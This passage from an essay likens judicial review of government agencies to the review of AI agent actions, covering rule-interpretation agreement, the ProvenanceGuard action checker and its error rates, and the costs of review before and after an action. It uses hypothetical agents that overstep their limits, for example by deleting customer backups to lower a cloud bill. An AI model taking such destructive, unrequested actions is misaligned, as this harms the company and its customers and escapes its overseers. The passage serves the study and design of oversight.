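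All of these numbers measure agreement, but interpreters can agree on a reading that the rule's author would reject, as He and colleagues acknowledge. One rewriting method turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for an original song or rhyme promoting positive behaviour, and judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. Seven people checked the rewrites for changes of meaning and rejected that one. But most of them accepted a rewrite of another rule that replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a ban on promoting or condoning it. A response that ignored torture would satisfy the ban but not the duty.

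Interpreters can also share a bias. All five models tended towards broad readings when nobody prescribed a method. If five reviewers read "get our cloud bill down" broadly, they might unanimously approve deleting the backups. A split panel is probably more informative than a unanimous one, because it gives the agent a good reason to ask the manager. The models were moderately sized and are now older, so current ones may disagree less.

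### Tracing an action back to the request

A reviewer can also look for the source of each action. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a program called ProvenanceGuard that examines an agent's proposed action before it runs. Provenance is the record of where something came from. The program looks for support in the user's request, the documentation of the agent's tools and the results of earlier steps, and makes three checks:

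- The tool must suit the task. If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
- The details must have a source. An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30, but $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
- The context must support only one action. If a user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it has to ask.

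The program ignores tools that only look things up. The last check withholds the agent's proposal from the reviewing model, which makes it harder for the model to rationalise the agent's choice. This check is more independent than review under *Loper Bright*, where judges know the government agency's view and may give it weight.

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with simply asking a model whether the action was misaligned, using 11 different models as the reviewer. On 148 faulty runs, most of which began with incomplete requests, ProvenanceGuard reduced the average share of faults missed from 44.3% to 2.1%. On 62 faulty runs from WorkBench, a set of workplace tasks, the share fell from 32.4% to 18.7%, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with ProvenanceGuard than with the simpler method. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted 13.0% of 326 successful WorkBench runs, compared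 with 31.2% for the simpler method. On another 34 runs where the agent had behaved properly, the rate of needless interruptions rose from 10.9% to 14.5%, but the sample is too small to show whether the rise is real. Each review cost about one cent.

Merrill holds that a government agency has no authority to act until it can trace that authority to a delegation from Congress. ProvenanceGuard similarly requires an AI agent to trace its authority, but its last check is stricter. A government agency has to show only that its choice lies within the power granted, not that its statute permits no other course of action. The manager's message supports at least four ways to lower the bill, so a strict version of the check would stop the agent from using any of them, including deleting the temporary files. The agent would lack authority simply because it had a choice of methods, even though the manager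 probably meant to leave that choice to the agent.

ProvenanceGuard avoids some of this by checking each action against a step in the agent's own plan. But the plan may be wrong, as She and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent's plan includes "delete the old customer backups", then the delete command matches that step, the file names are in the record, and there may be only one way to do it. The program could approve the deletion without checking where the plan came from. A court would not let a government agency prove its authority by citing its own memo. She and colleagues considered having the reviewer work out its own plan, but that would take longer, and the reviewer's plan might conflict with a good one. ProvenanceGuard also doesn't check free-form text, so it would check an email's recipient but not its message.

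### Before the action or after it

Courts mostly review government agencies after they have acted. They can cancel a decision or send it back for the agency to correct, but neither remedy would restore a deleted backup. Caputo notes that cancelling every decision of a faulty automated benefits system could leave millions of people in limbo. Still, a later reviewer can see what happened, compare many cases and improve the rules for next time. A manager who corrects the agent also knows what the message meant.

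A rough calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that one in every 100 actions the agent proposes is a mistake, which costs $1,000 for an idle machine and $500,000 for the backups. If the manager notices a wrongly stopped machine at once and restarts it, the mistake costs only $30. Each question still takes $50 of the manager's time, and a manager who reviews every action catches 95% of mistakes. The two automated reviewers have the average error rates from WorkBench, and the manager correctly decides whatever they flag. The expected cost per proposed action is then:

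| Review | Idle machine | Customer backups |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $5,000 |
| Manager corrects it at once | $0.30 | $5,000 |
| Model judges it beforehand | $19 | $1,636 |
| ProvenanceGuard checks it beforehand | $9 | $942 |
| Manager approves it beforehand | $51 | $300 |

For the idle machine, correction afterwards is by far the cheapest option, as long as someone notices in time. The simple model judge is worse than no review, because its false alarms cost more than the mistakes it prevents. For the backups, correction afterwards achieves nothing, but even a fairly inaccurate check beforehand removes most of the expected loss. The manager's approval is still much better than either automated reviewer. Review beforehand therefore suits irreversible actions. When the possible loss is this large, a person should do the review, with an automated check as an extra precaution. The three-year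 commitment needs the same kind of review as the backups, since the company can't cancel it on Monday.

Approval by the manager protects the company better than it protects the customers. If the manager writes "delete the customer backups", the deletion can be traced directly to the request, and the manager will approve it. A court, by contrast, would hear from the people affected if they sued. An irreversible action that affects outsiders may therefore need a reviewer other than the principal, such as the person responsible for the company's customer data.
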